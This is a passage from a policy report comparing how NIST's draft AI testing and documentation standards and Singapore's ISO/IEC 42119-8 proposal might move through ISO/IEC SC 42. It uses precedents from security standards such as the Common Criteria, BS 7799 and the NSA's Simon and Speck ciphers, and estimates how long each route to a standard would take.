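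| Validation | Checking that a system meets the needs of a particular use | The hospital checks that nurses can use it to write accurate notes |
| Testing | Measuring a characteristic by a fixed, repeatable procedure | An evaluator scores its answers to 500 set questions |

NIST took the meanings of verification and validation from ISO 9000, ISO's vocabulary for quality management, so SC 42's delegates should recognise them. The International Network would have to adjust, because its "evaluations" are tests in NIST's terms.

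Most specific methods would appear only in an appendix, if at all. NIST says this is because the methods vary widely, some are immature, and the field is changing too fast to standardise the details. It expects even the appendix to be incomplete. The Network's experience with token limits supports this caution.

NIST also doubts that some goals can be turned into tests. Evaluators can't easily hold constant everything that affects an AI system's behaviour, and their results often show what a system tends to do without establishing what it will do. For systems based on large language models, NIST thinks evaluators probably can't establish some characteristics with complete certainty.

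This omission matters a great deal for frontier safety. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. Under NIST's framework, the developer would state the objective, decide which measurable results count as help, and make sure the assessors were independent and had enough resources. The assessors would report what they couldn't measure and how uncertain their findings were. This would improve on ISO/IEC 42001, which doesn't call for independent testers of the model.

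But the framework would not specify how many beginners the assessors should recruit, how hard they should push the model, or which result should lead the developer to stop a release. Two developers could follow it faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. NIST AI 800-2 gives more specific advice on benchmarks, but it is separate from the zero drafts.

SC 42's members might also ask what the framework adds. The committee already has standards on testing AI systems and on verification and validation analysis. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, which reproduces the proposal for Singapore's standard, describes both as high-level guidance for any type of AI system, which is close to what NIST plans to write. NIST asked reviewers how its approach would fit with existing ISO/IEC guidance.

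Comments on the outline closed on 12 September 2025, according to NIST (2025), but on 30 July 2026 the project page still had only the outline. MLCommons reported in November 2025 that SC 42's two general standards on testing had already reached the publication stage.

### A fuller draft on documentation

Work on documentation has gone further. NIST published an outline on 12 September 2025 and took comments until 17 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation* (2025). The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026 and sets out templates for describing a dataset or a model to the public. NIST took comments on it until 16 September.

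The draft follows ISO/IEC's conventions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so an auditor could tell which parts a developer must follow.

The requirements are light, however. The basic template for a model has eight fields, on subjects such as training, evaluation and governance, but developers only have to fill in the one that identifies the model. A document could therefore conform without including any information about the model's safety.

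NIST also offers a more detailed default version that developers can follow instead. This version recommends but doesn't require that they report evaluation results, and it makes margins of error and information about third-party evaluation optional.

Oddly, the default version is stricter about datasets than about models. A dataset's provider must include a risk analysis if someone has publicly traced harm to that dataset or a similar one, but a model's developer only "should" include one if someone has traced harm to the model.

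NIST originally considered covering whole AI systems, but its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) proposed limiting the text to datasets and models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objected that many of AI's most significant risks come from the way components interact. It pointed to several research frameworks for documenting systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. In the July 2026 draft, NIST cites a lack of literature on documenting whole systems as the reason for the narrower scope, and leaves the subject to future work.

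NIST counts only a model's architecture and parameters as the model, so a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers falls outside the template. A developer could rely on such a filter to make a frontier model safe enough to release, and still complete every field in the template without mentioning the filter.

Under the draft, anyone can write a "profile" that adapts a template to a particular use, region or level of risk. A profile can add fields and make optional ones mandatory, but it can't weaken the template. The Network could therefore add frontier content without rewriting the standard, by writing a profile that requires frontier developers to report outside evaluations, the access they gave the evaluators, and how hard the evaluators tried to elicit dangerous capabilities.

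Such a profile would suit the allied governments because they could revise it without an ISO ballot. But countries outside the Network would have voted only on the template, so the most important requirements would still come from the allies alone. The idea also depends on SC 42 accepting the draft and keeping the profile mechanism.

### Whether NIST has submitted anything

When NIST released the documentation draft, it still described submission as a future step. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gives the same plan. ISO's (2026) list of proposals that went to ballot in August includes none from SC 42, as expected while NIST was still collecting comments.

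The next version of the documentation draft may be the final one. NIST would then send it to INCITS/AI. If the committee agreed to sponsor it, it would probably enter SC 42 as an ordinary new project with a draft attached. The testing text is further from submission because NIST has not yet published a full draft for comment.

### From AI Verify to an ISO/IEC project

Singapore started with tools for its own companies. AI Verify is a toolkit for testing AI systems. The regulator IMDA also produced a starter kit for testing the safety and reliability of applications built on language models. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox supports work on independent assurance of AI.

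The new standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, builds on all three, according to *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint statement by IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, the agency that represents the country in ISO.

The public documents support only part of that account. The proposal that went to SC 42 mentions Moonshot, the Singaporean software that the Network used for its language exercise, but not the AI Verify toolkit, the starter kit or the sandbox. The ideas in those three may well have shaped the proposal, because the same agencies were involved, but outsiders can't compare the wording because SC 42's working drafts aren't public.

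| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | MLCommons and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation announce an agreement on safety testing |
| November 2024 and February 2025 | The Network presents two joint tests that the proposal later cites |
| 10 June 2025 | Ballot on the new project closes |
| 12 September 2025 | Project begins |
| 20 to 24 April 2026 | SC 42 meets in Singapore, with the draft on its agenda |
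| June 2026 | ISO still lists the project at its first drafting stage |

The ballot date comes from ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, and the start date from DIN, the German national body. The project belongs to SC 42's joint working group with SC 7. ISO lists the planned document as a Technical Specification, so it needs only one more vote before publication. No later ballot appears in the public record, and DIN still listed the project as an approved work item in July 2026.

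SC 42's members had finished voting on the proposal ten months before Singapore's announcement of April 2026. The announcement was news only because of the meeting, where Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, including delegations from China, the United States and Britain.

Singapore also used the week to train people from countries with less experience of AI standards. It ran a workshop with ANSI, the American national standards body, for Southeast Asian countries, and hosted an ISO workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. This training could reduce abstentions in a later vote.

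### What the new standard would cover

The standard would apply to generative AI systems that take text prompts and produce text, such as chatbots and document summarisers. It would cover two main ways of testing them, benchmarking and red-teaming. In benchmarking, an evaluator scores the system on a fixed set of tasks against criteria chosen in advance.

The proposal treats these methods as complementary, and the plan is to explain the strengths and limits of each. Benchmarks make systems easier to compare but can reveal only the problems their designers thought of. Red-teamers can find new problems, but two teams may find different ones.

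The project's emphasis may have shifted from red-teaming toward benchmarking. The scope that SC 42's members voted on names red-teaming, while benchmarking appears only in the supporting explanation. By November 2025 MLCommons was describing the project as an effort to define good benchmarks, and in April 2026 Singapore put benchmarking first. MLCommons makes benchmarks, so its description may reflect its own interests as much as the draft.

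Red-teaming under the standard would cover only attacks made through prompts. It would leave out data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs that data from the model. The drafters justify this limit by saying that governments and companies mostly red-team AI through prompts.

Like NIST, the drafters chose not to set numerical requirements. They promise to describe what an assessment should achieve without specifying details such as a minimum number of prompts. That makes the text easier to agree on and slower to become outdated, but it could leave much unclear about what a passing result means.

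For example, suppose a company tries 20 prompts meant to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and none succeeds. Even if the 20 were a random sample of such prompts, the company could rule out only a true success rate above about 14%, at 95% confidence. If 1,000 prompts had failed, it could rule out a rate above about 0.3%. Either test might satisfy a rule to test "adequately". Neither figure would be a safe estimate of the risk, because attackers choose the prompts that work best.

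Some of the standard would still be useful for frontier models. Developers need to know whether a model's refusals hold up against jailbreaks, and the standard should help them test this in a comparable way. But the risks listed in the proposal are mostly those of everyday products, such as false statements, toxic language, bias and leaks of sensitive data. It doesn't list tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A standard on text-to-text systems also doesn't obviously cover agents that use tools to carry out long tasks.

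### The part played by MLCommons

MLCommons worked with Singapore before the proposal reached SC 42. In May 2024 it agreed with the AI Verify Foundation to develop a common approach to testing the safety of generative AI, which MLCommons (2024) hoped would become a baseline accepted around the world. In February 2025 the two released a French-language version of AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, at the Paris AI summit (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025).

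In SC 42, MLCommons is working on ISO/IEC 42119-8 and on ISO/IEC 42003, which will explain how to apply the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. MLCommons wants ISO/IEC 42003 to show companies how to use benchmarks throughout a system's life, not only before release. SC 42's two general testing standards already cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples.

MLCommons argues that ISO should set broad objectives that many countries can accept, and that benchmark organisations should turn them into precise measurements that they can update quickly. This could keep the numbers from going out of date between revisions of a standard.

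It would also move the decision about how demanding the test is out of SC 42. If the standard sets no minimum number of prompts and companies rely on a benchmark to fill the gap, the benchmark's maintainers will largely make that decision. A national body can vote on the standard but not on the benchmark. MLCommons lets anyone join the working group that develops its safety benchmarks, which helps, but a place in a working group is not the same as a national vote. MLCommons also has an interest in this arrangement because it publishes benchmarks.

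### Comparing the two

| | NIST on documentation | NIST on testing | Singapore's ISO/IEC 42119-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | About 16 months from launch to a first full draft | Four months to an outline, and no full draft a year later | Seven months from the Paris joint test to the start of the project, which was still in drafting ten months later |
| Who joined before submission | Anyone who sent NIST comments | Anyone who sent NIST comments | Singaporean agencies and, on related tests, MLCommons and the Network |
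| Text that survived | None to judge, as NIST has not submitted it | None to judge, as NIST has not submitted it | Unknown, as the drafts aren't public |
| Frontier-specific content | None required, though a profile could add it | None in the main text | Prompt attacks on safeguards, but no named tests for dangerous capabilities |

Singapore reached SC 42 much sooner, but its method may not produce a standard sooner. NIST spends longer at the start, hoping to save time later. ISO/IEC 23894 took 44 months from approval to publication. NIST's documentation text had already taken 18 months when comments closed in September 2026, so SC 42 would have to finish it in about 26 months to match that total. A good first draft could make that possible, but it is less likely if delegates reopen the scope, as critics of the narrower version might encourage.

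NIST's consultation is more open than Singapore's early work appears to have been. Anyone can read NIST's outline and draft for free, experts from any country can comment, and the comments become part of the public record. But Singapore's proposal gave other countries a formal say much earlier. Their experts have been able to help write the text since the 2025 ballot, while foreign readers of NIST's drafts can only send suggestions for NIST to accept or reject.

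### Which parts are allied

Neither project is a full trial of the two-stage route, because no allied venue agreed on either text before its sponsor took it forward.

The NIST project is almost entirely national. NIST chose the topics, its staff write the drafts, and a US committee will decide whether to sponsor them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) called NIST's role in preparing the drafts essential to maintaining American leadership in AI. NIST works with allies separately, through NIST AI 800-2.

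Singapore's project draws more on allied governments' work than NIST's zero drafts do. The proposal cites the Network's joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025 as evidence that governments combine benchmarks with red-teaming. It also cites a red-teaming guide from Japan's institute and Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI built. Singapore had helped run both tests, so it brought SC 42 practical experience gained with other governments.

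The rest looks like ordinary national sponsorship. Singapore's own agencies developed the toolkit and the starter kit, and Singapore submitted the proposal itself. The Network doesn't appear to have approved it. The proposal also couldn't have drawn on the Network's guide, which came out more than a year after the ballot closed.

If the project remains at the drafting stage, experts from Singapore, Britain or any other participating country can still propose the guide's reporting rules to the working group. The rules on recording model versions, settings and margins of error would fit the standard's planned advice on documentation. They would also help readers of a test report notice if a company had tried only 20 prompts.

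## What earlier security standards show about votes and trust

SC 42 does not appear to have voted yet on a text that allied governments finished first. SC 27, an older ISO/IEC subcommittee that writes security standards, has dealt with four texts that began in one country or a few. It accepted two almost unchanged, borrowed the structure of the third and refused the fourth.

| Text | Origin | First version | ISO/IEC outcome |
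|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, for evaluating secure products | United States, Canada and several European governments | Joint project began in 1993, version 1.0 in 1996 | ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999 |
| BS 7799, on managing information security | Britain | British Standard in 1995 | ISO/IEC 17799 in 2000, ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005 |
| Cybersecurity Framework | NIST | 2014 | Technical Report 27103 in 2018, Technical Specification 27110 in 2021 |
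| Simon and Speck, two ciphers | US National Security Agency (NSA) | 2013 | Refused by SC 27 in 2018 |

### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is the closest precedent for the two-stage route, because several allied governments agreed on it before ISO published it. It is a method for specifying and evaluating the security features of IT products such as firewalls.

The project was meant to avoid duplicated work. The United States issued criteria in 1983, and Canada and several European countries later developed theirs, according to *CC Documentation*, an archived US government page. A company selling in all these markets might need several evaluations of the same product. The organisations behind the three sets of criteria began drafting a common set in June 1993, according to an encyclopedia entry from EBSCO.

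The allies released version 1.0 for comment in January 1996, tried it out on real products and revised it extensively. Version 2.0 followed in spring 1998, and ISO adopted it the next year. The ISO process led to only minor changes, which the allies copied into their own version 2.1 so that the two texts matched.

ISO was already looking for a text like this. It had started work on evaluation criteria in 1990, three years before the allied project, and had assigned the work to SC 27. There appears to be no public record of serious opposition or of the vote count. According to the project's own website, Common Criteria, the allies went to ISO to gain more contributors and international endorsement. The text changed little, so they seem to have gained mostly endorsement.

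Governments decided among themselves whose security evaluations to trust, without a vote of ISO's members. In October 1998, Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreed to recognise one another's certificates (Route Fifty, *U.S., four nations agree on security evaluation criteria*, 1998). Australia and New Zealand signed a year later (NSA, *Australia and New Zealand Join International Computer Security Product Arrangement*, 1999), and by May 2000 the agreement had 13 signatories, all rich democracies (NSA, *Membership in International Computer Security Arrangement Increases to Thirteen Nations*, 2000).

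A country outside the group could use ISO/IEC 15408, but the signatories had no duty to accept that country's certificates. Similarly, if SC 42 approved the Network's reporting rules, UK AISI could still decline to rely on results from an evaluator in Brazil that followed them perfectly.

Trust within the group also had limits. In 2012 the signatories planned to lower the highest level of evaluation they would recognise from one another, according to the online encyclopedia entry *IEC 15408*. They have also relied more on protection profiles, shared lists of requirements for one type of product. The evaluation laboratory atsec reports in *as you like it* that the share of evaluations claiming a profile rose from about half in 2012 to nearly three-quarters some years later. National schemes still certify products under the Common Criteria, and the United States now accepts only evaluations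 based on a profile.

### BS 7799

BS 7799 reached ISO without a group of allied governments behind it. It began as a British government code of practice for information security. The British Standards Institution (BSI) made it a British Standard in 1995 and revised it in 1999. According to its own *Information Security* (2002), BSI then led a drive to have it accepted worldwide.

The standard had two parts, a code of practice and requirements for certification. BSI submitted only the code, which went onto the fast track in October 1999. The ballot closed in August 2000. Delegates agreed on eight minor changes that autumn, and ISO (2000) published the code as ISO/IEC 17799 on 30 November, about 13 months after submission.

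The opposition seems to have come mainly from rich countries. Michael Rasmussen, an analyst at Forrester Research, claimed in ESJ's *Evaluating the New ISO 17799 Standard* (2005) that every G7 country except Britain voted against the code, and that smaller countries carried it. No official tally appears to be public, but the voting rules allow a rough check. ISO's *Result of voting* for a different ballot shows that no more than a quarter of the votes could be against. If the same limit applied to the British code, it could have passed with six noes only if at least 18 countries voted yes, for a total of at least 24 votes. Only 14 countries voted in the other ballot, so if Rasmussen is right, the British code attracted far more interest.

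Critics complained that the fast track left little chance to resolve conflicts with existing standards and that the code lacked technical depth, according to SC Media's *ISO 17799*. Others objected mainly to its status as a standard. Alicia Clay, NIST's representative on the committee that edited it, said in CIO's *Standards für IT-Sicherheit* that many countries would gladly have accepted it as a technical report, which carries less weight.

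Countries that disliked ISO/IEC 17799, the code of practice for information security, had to seek changes after publication. By November 2002 the United States strongly favoured a major revision, which was already under way, according to NIST's *International Standard ISO/IEC 17799:2000 Code of Practice for Information Security Management* (2002). NIST thought the code too general to support certification or a detailed security review. The revision had a German and a British editor and took nearly five years. The new edition of June 2005 added some controls and dropped or merged others.

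*Business Impacts of International Standards for Information Security Management* traces ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 to BS 7799. In 2002 ISO/IEC had no plans to adopt the certification part of BS 7799, but in 2005 it replaced that part with ISO/IEC 27001. The code of practice is now ISO/IEC 27002. Organisations around the world seek certification to 27001 and use 27002 for guidance on controls.

Smaller countries had practical reasons to support the code. South Africa's standards bureau had been developing its own code from BS 7799 since early 2000, months before the ballot closed, according to ITWeb's *BS7799 accepted as international information security standard* (2000). A yes vote gave South Africa an international version of a text it had already chosen. Some countries will probably see the Network's guide the same way if their evaluators already use it.

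Backhouse, Hsu and Silva (2006), in *Circuits of power in creating de jure standards*, examined how outside events, powerful organisations and group membership shaped the standard's success. A British scheme called c:cure, which certified companies against BS 7799, failed to win acceptance even in its own country, though its backers stressed technical rigour. They withdrew it in 2000, the year the code became an international standard. Silva, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Resistance and power in a security certification scheme*, interviewed 14 people involved and concluded that organisations didn't see the scheme as legitimate and that its backers had no way to compel them.

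### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide that organises security work into functions. The first version, from 2014, had five: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. SC 27 used this structure but did not adopt the text.

ISO published Technical Report 27103 in February 2018, four years after NIST's first version. It explains how to use existing ISO and IEC standards within a cybersecurity framework (ISO, 2018). In February 2021, ISO published Technical Specification 27110, which gives guidance to anyone creating such a framework, whatever the type or size of their organisation. Its table of contents lists five core concepts with the same names, in the same order (ISO, 2021).

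The matching structure is stronger evidence here than for the AI Risk Management Framework, since two committees are unlikely to have chosen the same five verbs in the same order by chance. But the match doesn't show that NIST submitted its text. There appears to be no public record of a vote showing who objected, and neither document is a full international standard.

The changes were larger than in the first two cases. SC 27 turned a national guide to reducing security risks into general advice on building a framework, which another government could follow without adopting NIST's. That probably made the result easier to accept, but it also made it less useful to a company that wants to know what to do, and NIST's own framework remains better known. SC 27 still considers the subject worth covering, and ISO (2026) replaced the 2018 report with a Technical Specification in February.

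### Simon and Speck

Simon and Speck are block ciphers, algorithms that encrypt data in fixed-size blocks. The NSA designed them for small devices with little computing power and made them public in 2013. In 2014, the US national body proposed them for ISO/IEC 29192-2, a standard on lightweight ciphers. According to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper*, the reason was that the Department of Defense wanted to buy secure equipment on the commercial market.

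SC 27 did not object to outside ciphers. Tech Monitor noted that the standard already included one from Orange Labs and one from Sony. But of the first four countries to respond, Russia and the United States were in favour, and Norway and Germany were against. Critics asked for a design rationale, which explains the choices behind a cipher and the attacks its designers tried. The NSA's representatives replied that providing one was not the designers' job.

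Three ballots followed.

| Ballot | Yes | No | Share in favour | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% | The editors dropped all versions with blocks smaller than 128 bits |
| Summer 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% | Delegates called another ballot because serious objections remained |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% | The working group voted to cancel the project |

These counts come from experts who took part and were critical of the NSA, but other accounts fit them. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) reported that the first ballot fell one vote short of two-thirds and that the second passed by one vote. The NSA agrees that it had a majority each time but gives the effective requirement as 75%. It may mean the test at the next stage, where no more than a quarter of votes can be against. In the second ballot, 32% of votes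 were against, so the ciphers would have failed at that stage unless some countries had changed their votes or others had voted yes.

The NSA gave a design rationale in 2017, but it relied heavily on analysis that outside researchers had already published. Delegates particularly wanted to know how the designers had chosen the number of rounds, the repeated steps that scramble the data. Too few rounds can leave a cipher open to attack. They also asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 of every attack that academics later found, and whether it knew of others. The NSA's representatives refused to answer either question. In its information paper, published after the project ended, the NSA stated that it knows of no way to exploit the ciphers.

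In April 2018, eight of the 16 countries at the working group's meeting in Wuhan voted to cancel, four voted for another ballot and four abstained. The group said its decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security. It also worried that the dispute was hurting ISO's reputation and affecting other projects.

SC 31, a different subcommittee that deals with automatic identification, then accepted the same ciphers for use in radio frequency identification (RFID) tags. ISO (2018) published the Simon standard in October, and IEC (2018) published the Speck standard in November, seven months after the refusal. Both now have 2026 editions. According to ISO (2026), the current Simon standard supports 64-bit blocks, a size that the NSA's editors had dropped in SC 27 after delegates objected. It is unclear how many RFID products use either cipher.

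Under the two-stage route, a refusal in SC 42 might therefore not be final, because a sponsor could take part of an AI text to another committee. That would be risky, since a committee with less experience of testing AI may be less likely to notice problems, and delegates who voted no the first time would have more reason to distrust the sponsor.

### Can outsiders change or refuse a finished text?

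Critics of the two-stage route argue that countries outside the allied group receive a finished text and can do little more than approve it. Supporters reply that those countries can amend or reject the text by ballot.

The Simon and Speck ballots show that countries can block a proposal. Eight no votes stopped one that the United States had pursued for more than three years, even though most of the countries voting supported it. But 26 national bodies abstained in the first ballot, more than voted yes and no combined. Many national bodies lack the expertise to judge every proposal, so they abstain or approve by default. Fewer countries have their own evaluators for frontier AI, so the right to refuse may be of little use to most members.

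Amending a text is harder. ISO's members made only minor changes to the Common Criteria and, at first, to the British code. With Simon and Speck, they got the editors to drop the versions with small blocks but couldn't get the explanation they wanted. SC 27 made deep changes in only two cases. With the Cybersecurity Framework, it wrote its own documents, and after 2000, two editors from different countries revised the British code.

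The critics are therefore mostly right about amendment, especially when a text skips the drafting stages. The new adoption process carries the same risk as the old fast track, because an approved text can be published unchanged. In the British case, the later revision took more than three times as long as the original approval.

But the critics may be wrong about who would object. Countries without a text of their own can welcome a finished one, as South Africa did. Countries with the expertise and interests to want something different are more likely to resist. For frontier AI, these would include China, which has its own developers, and could include rich countries outside the Network, such as Germany, which opposed Simon and Speck.

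SC 27 already had a project on the subject when the Common Criteria were being drafted, and the drafters published an early version for comment three years before ISO adopted the final one. The Network might reduce the problem in a similar way, by sending its drafts on testing to the working group on the 42119 series before its own members settle the text.

### Texts from security agencies

Much of the distrust of Simon and Speck came from Dual EC, an earlier NSA design for generating the random numbers that encryption relies on. Ashur and Luykx report in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that ISO made Dual EC a standard in November 2005, before NIST did. In 2007 mathematicians showed that it could hide a back door that would let the NSA read encrypted messages undetected.

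Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, later leaked documents showing that the agency had sought money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Menn reports that ISO and other standards groups then retracted their endorsements of Dual EC. When delegates from Germany, Japan and Israel, all close US partners, opposed Simon and Speck, they cited this history or voiced similar distrust.

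The votes on these texts were a poor guide to their security. ISO's members approved Dual EC without finding its flaw, and they may have rejected two sound ciphers, Simon and Speck. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that the two had back doors (*Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, 2018). Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, though he told Menn that trust in US government participants was "now non-existent".

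A security agency's involvement doesn't always stop ISO from adopting a standard. The NSA and NIST jointly wrote one of the drafts that led to the Common Criteria, which ISO adopted with little change. That was before the Snowden leaks, and several governments had shared the drafting. Delegates could also read each requirement and judge whether it made sense, whereas a cipher can have a weakness that only its designer knows about.

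The choice of editors probably mattered too. Two members of the NSA's design team edited the Simon and Speck project, so critics had to send their objections to the people whose work they were criticising. The revision of the British code had editors from two countries, which was a better arrangement. ANSI told Menn that it had only forwarded the NSA's proposals to ISO and had not endorsed them, so its involvement offered little reassurance either.

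Some AI safety institutes could face similar suspicion. CAISSI, for example, works on national security threats, and the NSA helped write its October 2026 incident practices. Delegates could read those practices in full, so a hidden flaw is unlikely. They would have more reason to worry if the Network asked them to accept a test whose questions only a few governments could see.

The sponsor of an AI standard could also influence it without hiding anything. For example, a rule might require tests for dangers common in open Chinese models but not for those common in closed American models. The Network could address suspicions of such bias by publishing the reasons for each requirement, with results from several countries' models. If an institute has to withhold some test data, it should explain why and let experts from a country outside the Network inspect the data in confidence.

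Allied governments can't count on one another's votes, either. Japan's delegates were among the opponents of Simon and Speck, and Japan now belongs to the Network. An institute that refused to explain part of a testing method could lose support within the Network as well as outside it.

### How frontier AI differs

Security products are easier to evaluate than frontier models. Under the Common Criteria, a developer specifies a product's security features, and a laboratory checks whether they meet the requirements. Evaluators of a frontier model often want to know what it can do beyond anything its developer specified, such as help with a cyberattack, and a checklist of expected features would miss such abilities.

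Products can also change after certification. *IEC 15408* reports complaints that no one controls how a certified product is made, and that the Common Criteria have no permanently staffed body to monitor compliance. The problem would be worse for AI, because a developer can update an online model, or weaken its safeguards, without a customer noticing. An AI certificate would need to name the exact version and settings, and it would give little assurance about the next release.

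Outside researchers could study the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers without anyone's permission. The NSA counts more than 70 papers on their security, but critics still wanted to know more. Most of the strongest AI models are closed, so a national body may be unable to repeat the tests behind a proposed standard. In that case, its delegates would have to trust the institutes' results more than cryptographers were willing to trust the NSA.

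In one respect, an AI testing standard should be easier to pass than a cipher. Delegates mostly have to accept or reject a cipher whole, because changing a few steps could make it insecure. They can amend a testing procedure line by line and drop the parts that only one country understands. The allies would need to send the standard through a process that allows amendments, and accept the resulting text.

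## How long the whole sequence takes, and keeping both texts current

Letting countries amend a text takes longer than only asking them to accept it. The allies will probably want to change their own text while they wait, so the length of the wait affects whether the two versions still agree at the end.

### Durations so far

The table lists the first version that outsiders could read separately from the finished international text. All durations are counted from the date in the second column. Entries for texts still being drafted show their status as of July 2026. The US incident practices came out in October 2026.

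| Text | Start | First public version | International text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network's guide to automated tests | Network launched, November 2024 | Finished guide, 20 months | None so far |
| NIST's zero draft on documentation | Project launched, March 2025 | Full draft, 16 months | None so far |
| NIST's zero draft on testing | Project launched, March 2025 | Outline, 4 months; no full draft at 16 months | None so far |
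| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Request for information, July 2021 | Concept paper, 5 months; version 1.0, 18 months | None |
| US practices for AI incidents | Workshop, May 2026 | Finished practices in October 2026, 5 months | None |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | Project approved, June 2019 | Draft, 31 months | 44 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management systems | August 2020 | Draft, 26 months | 40 months |
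| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | August 2022 | Draft, 18 months | 34 months |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, testing generative AI | September 2025 | None after 10 months | Still in drafting in July 2026 |

AI Standards Hub dates the pre-draft stage of ISO/IEC 42001 to 26 August 2020 and the draft to 9 November 2022. It also lists a January 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 23894. DIN's *Information technology* gives a start date of 9 August 2022 for ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing how an AI system affects people and society, and lists drafts from February 2024 and February 2025. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) records publication in late May 2025, about ten weeks before the due date, which was exactly three years after the start.

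The comparison makes SC 42 look somewhat faster than it is because the two counts start at different points. The Network's 20 months include the time its members spent getting organised and running joint tests, while the ISO/IEC figures leave out the months a sponsor spends winning approval for a project.

A single government agency writes a text fastest, in 5 to 18 months. The Network's text took a little longer than NIST's risk framework, and SC 42's took about twice as long as either.

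A draft standard can be useful before publication. British readers with a free BSI website account could read and comment on the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 about 13 months before the final version appeared. They could have started preparing then, at the risk that delegates would change the requirements.

### Three ways to arrange the stages

The first public version and the international text can be far apart, so any estimate of the whole sequence needs both dates. The calculations below rest on these assumptions:

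- The allied stage takes 20 months, as it did for the Network's first guide.
- Six months pass between a proposal to SC 42 and the start of the project. The ballot takes 12 weeks, and Singapore's project began three months after its ballot closed.
- The project then takes 36 months, with 24 before the enquiry draft and 12 after it. Three SC 42 standards took 34, 40 and 44 months, so this is slightly optimistic.
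- A national body agrees to sponsor the text at once, and no draft fails a vote.
- The result is a full international standard, and work in SC 42 doesn't delay the allied text.

If the stages run one after the other, the allies publish their text in month 20 and the ISO/IEC project starts in month 26. The enquiry draft appears in month 50 and the standard in month 62.

Under the overlapping arrangement, a national body proposes the project while the allies are still writing. The Network's members reached a preliminary consensus in December 2025, 13 months after the launch. A proposal made then, with the agreed principles as its outline, would have led to a project in month 19 and a standard in month 55, seven months sooner than without the overlap.

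In the mature-draft case, the stages still run one after another, but the good allied text cuts the time SC 42 needs to reach an enquiry draft from 24 months to 12. ISO/IEC publishes the standard in month 50.

| Arrangement | Allied text | ISO/IEC project starts | Enquiry draft | International standard | Date, counting from November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | Month 20 | Month 26 | Month 50 | Month 62 | January 2030 |
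| Project proposed during allied work | Month 20 | Month 19 | Month 43 | Month 55 | June 2029 |
| Mature draft halves drafting time | Month 20 | Month 26 | Month 38 | Month 50 | January 2029 |
| Early proposal and mature draft together | Month 20 | Month 19 | Month 31 | Month 43 | June 2028 |
| SC 42 alone, with no allied stage | None | Month 6 | Month 30 | Month 42 | May 2028 |

The last row is awkward for supporters of the two-stage route, because going straight to SC 42 produces the international standard 20 months sooner than the plain sequence. For the sequence to catch up, the allied draft would have to cut SC 42's drafting time from 24 months to four. The allied stage does produce a usable text earlier, in month 20 rather than month 30 or 42.

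This comparison assumes that SC 42 could write the standard without the allies' experience. That assumption is reasonable for benchmark reporting but doubtful for capability elicitation, where a direct project might reach the end of its 36 months without any agreement.

The totals are sensitive to the assumed project lengths and starting point. With the project lengths SC 42 has recorded, the plain sequence takes between 60 and 70 months. Counting from the San Diego meeting, the allied stage takes only seven months and the total falls to 49 months. That is probably a fairer guide to the Network's next text, since its members have already set up the network.

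A sponsor in a hurry could use the adoption process instead. With 16 weeks of voting and six months allowed for preparation and publication, an international text could appear around month 30, though other countries would lose the chance to amend it.

### Whether a mature draft saves time

No one appears to have measured the time saved. NIST hopes its zero drafts will save standards bodies time, but it gives no estimate and hasn't submitted a draft yet.

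Older cases offer some encouragement. The British security code and the Common Criteria each became international standards in about a year, but ISO's members barely changed either text. They show that a vote on a finished text is quick, but not that a good first draft helps a committee rewrite a text faster.

SC 42's record is less encouraging. The drafters of ISO/IEC 42001 started from ISO's template for management system standards and still needed 26 months to produce a public draft. ISO/IEC 23894 follows the clauses of an existing risk standard, and its draft took longer. A good starting structure didn't make either project short, though neither is a fair test because the drafters had to write the AI content themselves.

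A mature draft also can't do much to shorten the later part of the process. The three standards took 12 to 16 months to get from first public draft to publication, and much of that time goes on translation, ballots and replies to comments. The calculation therefore halves the time before the first public draft, the only part where a large saving is possible, though the size of that saving is a guess.

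SC 42's workload could cancel out the saving. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) counted 32 published documents and 44 active projects. A year later the figures were 40 and 61. To finish 61 projects in three years, the committee would have to publish about 20 a year, but its published total grew by only eight that year. That increase may not count new editions that replaced old ones, and not every project has to finish. Still, the committee listed training new editors as a difficulty, and an allied draft would compete for the same editors.

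### What happens to AI in the meantime

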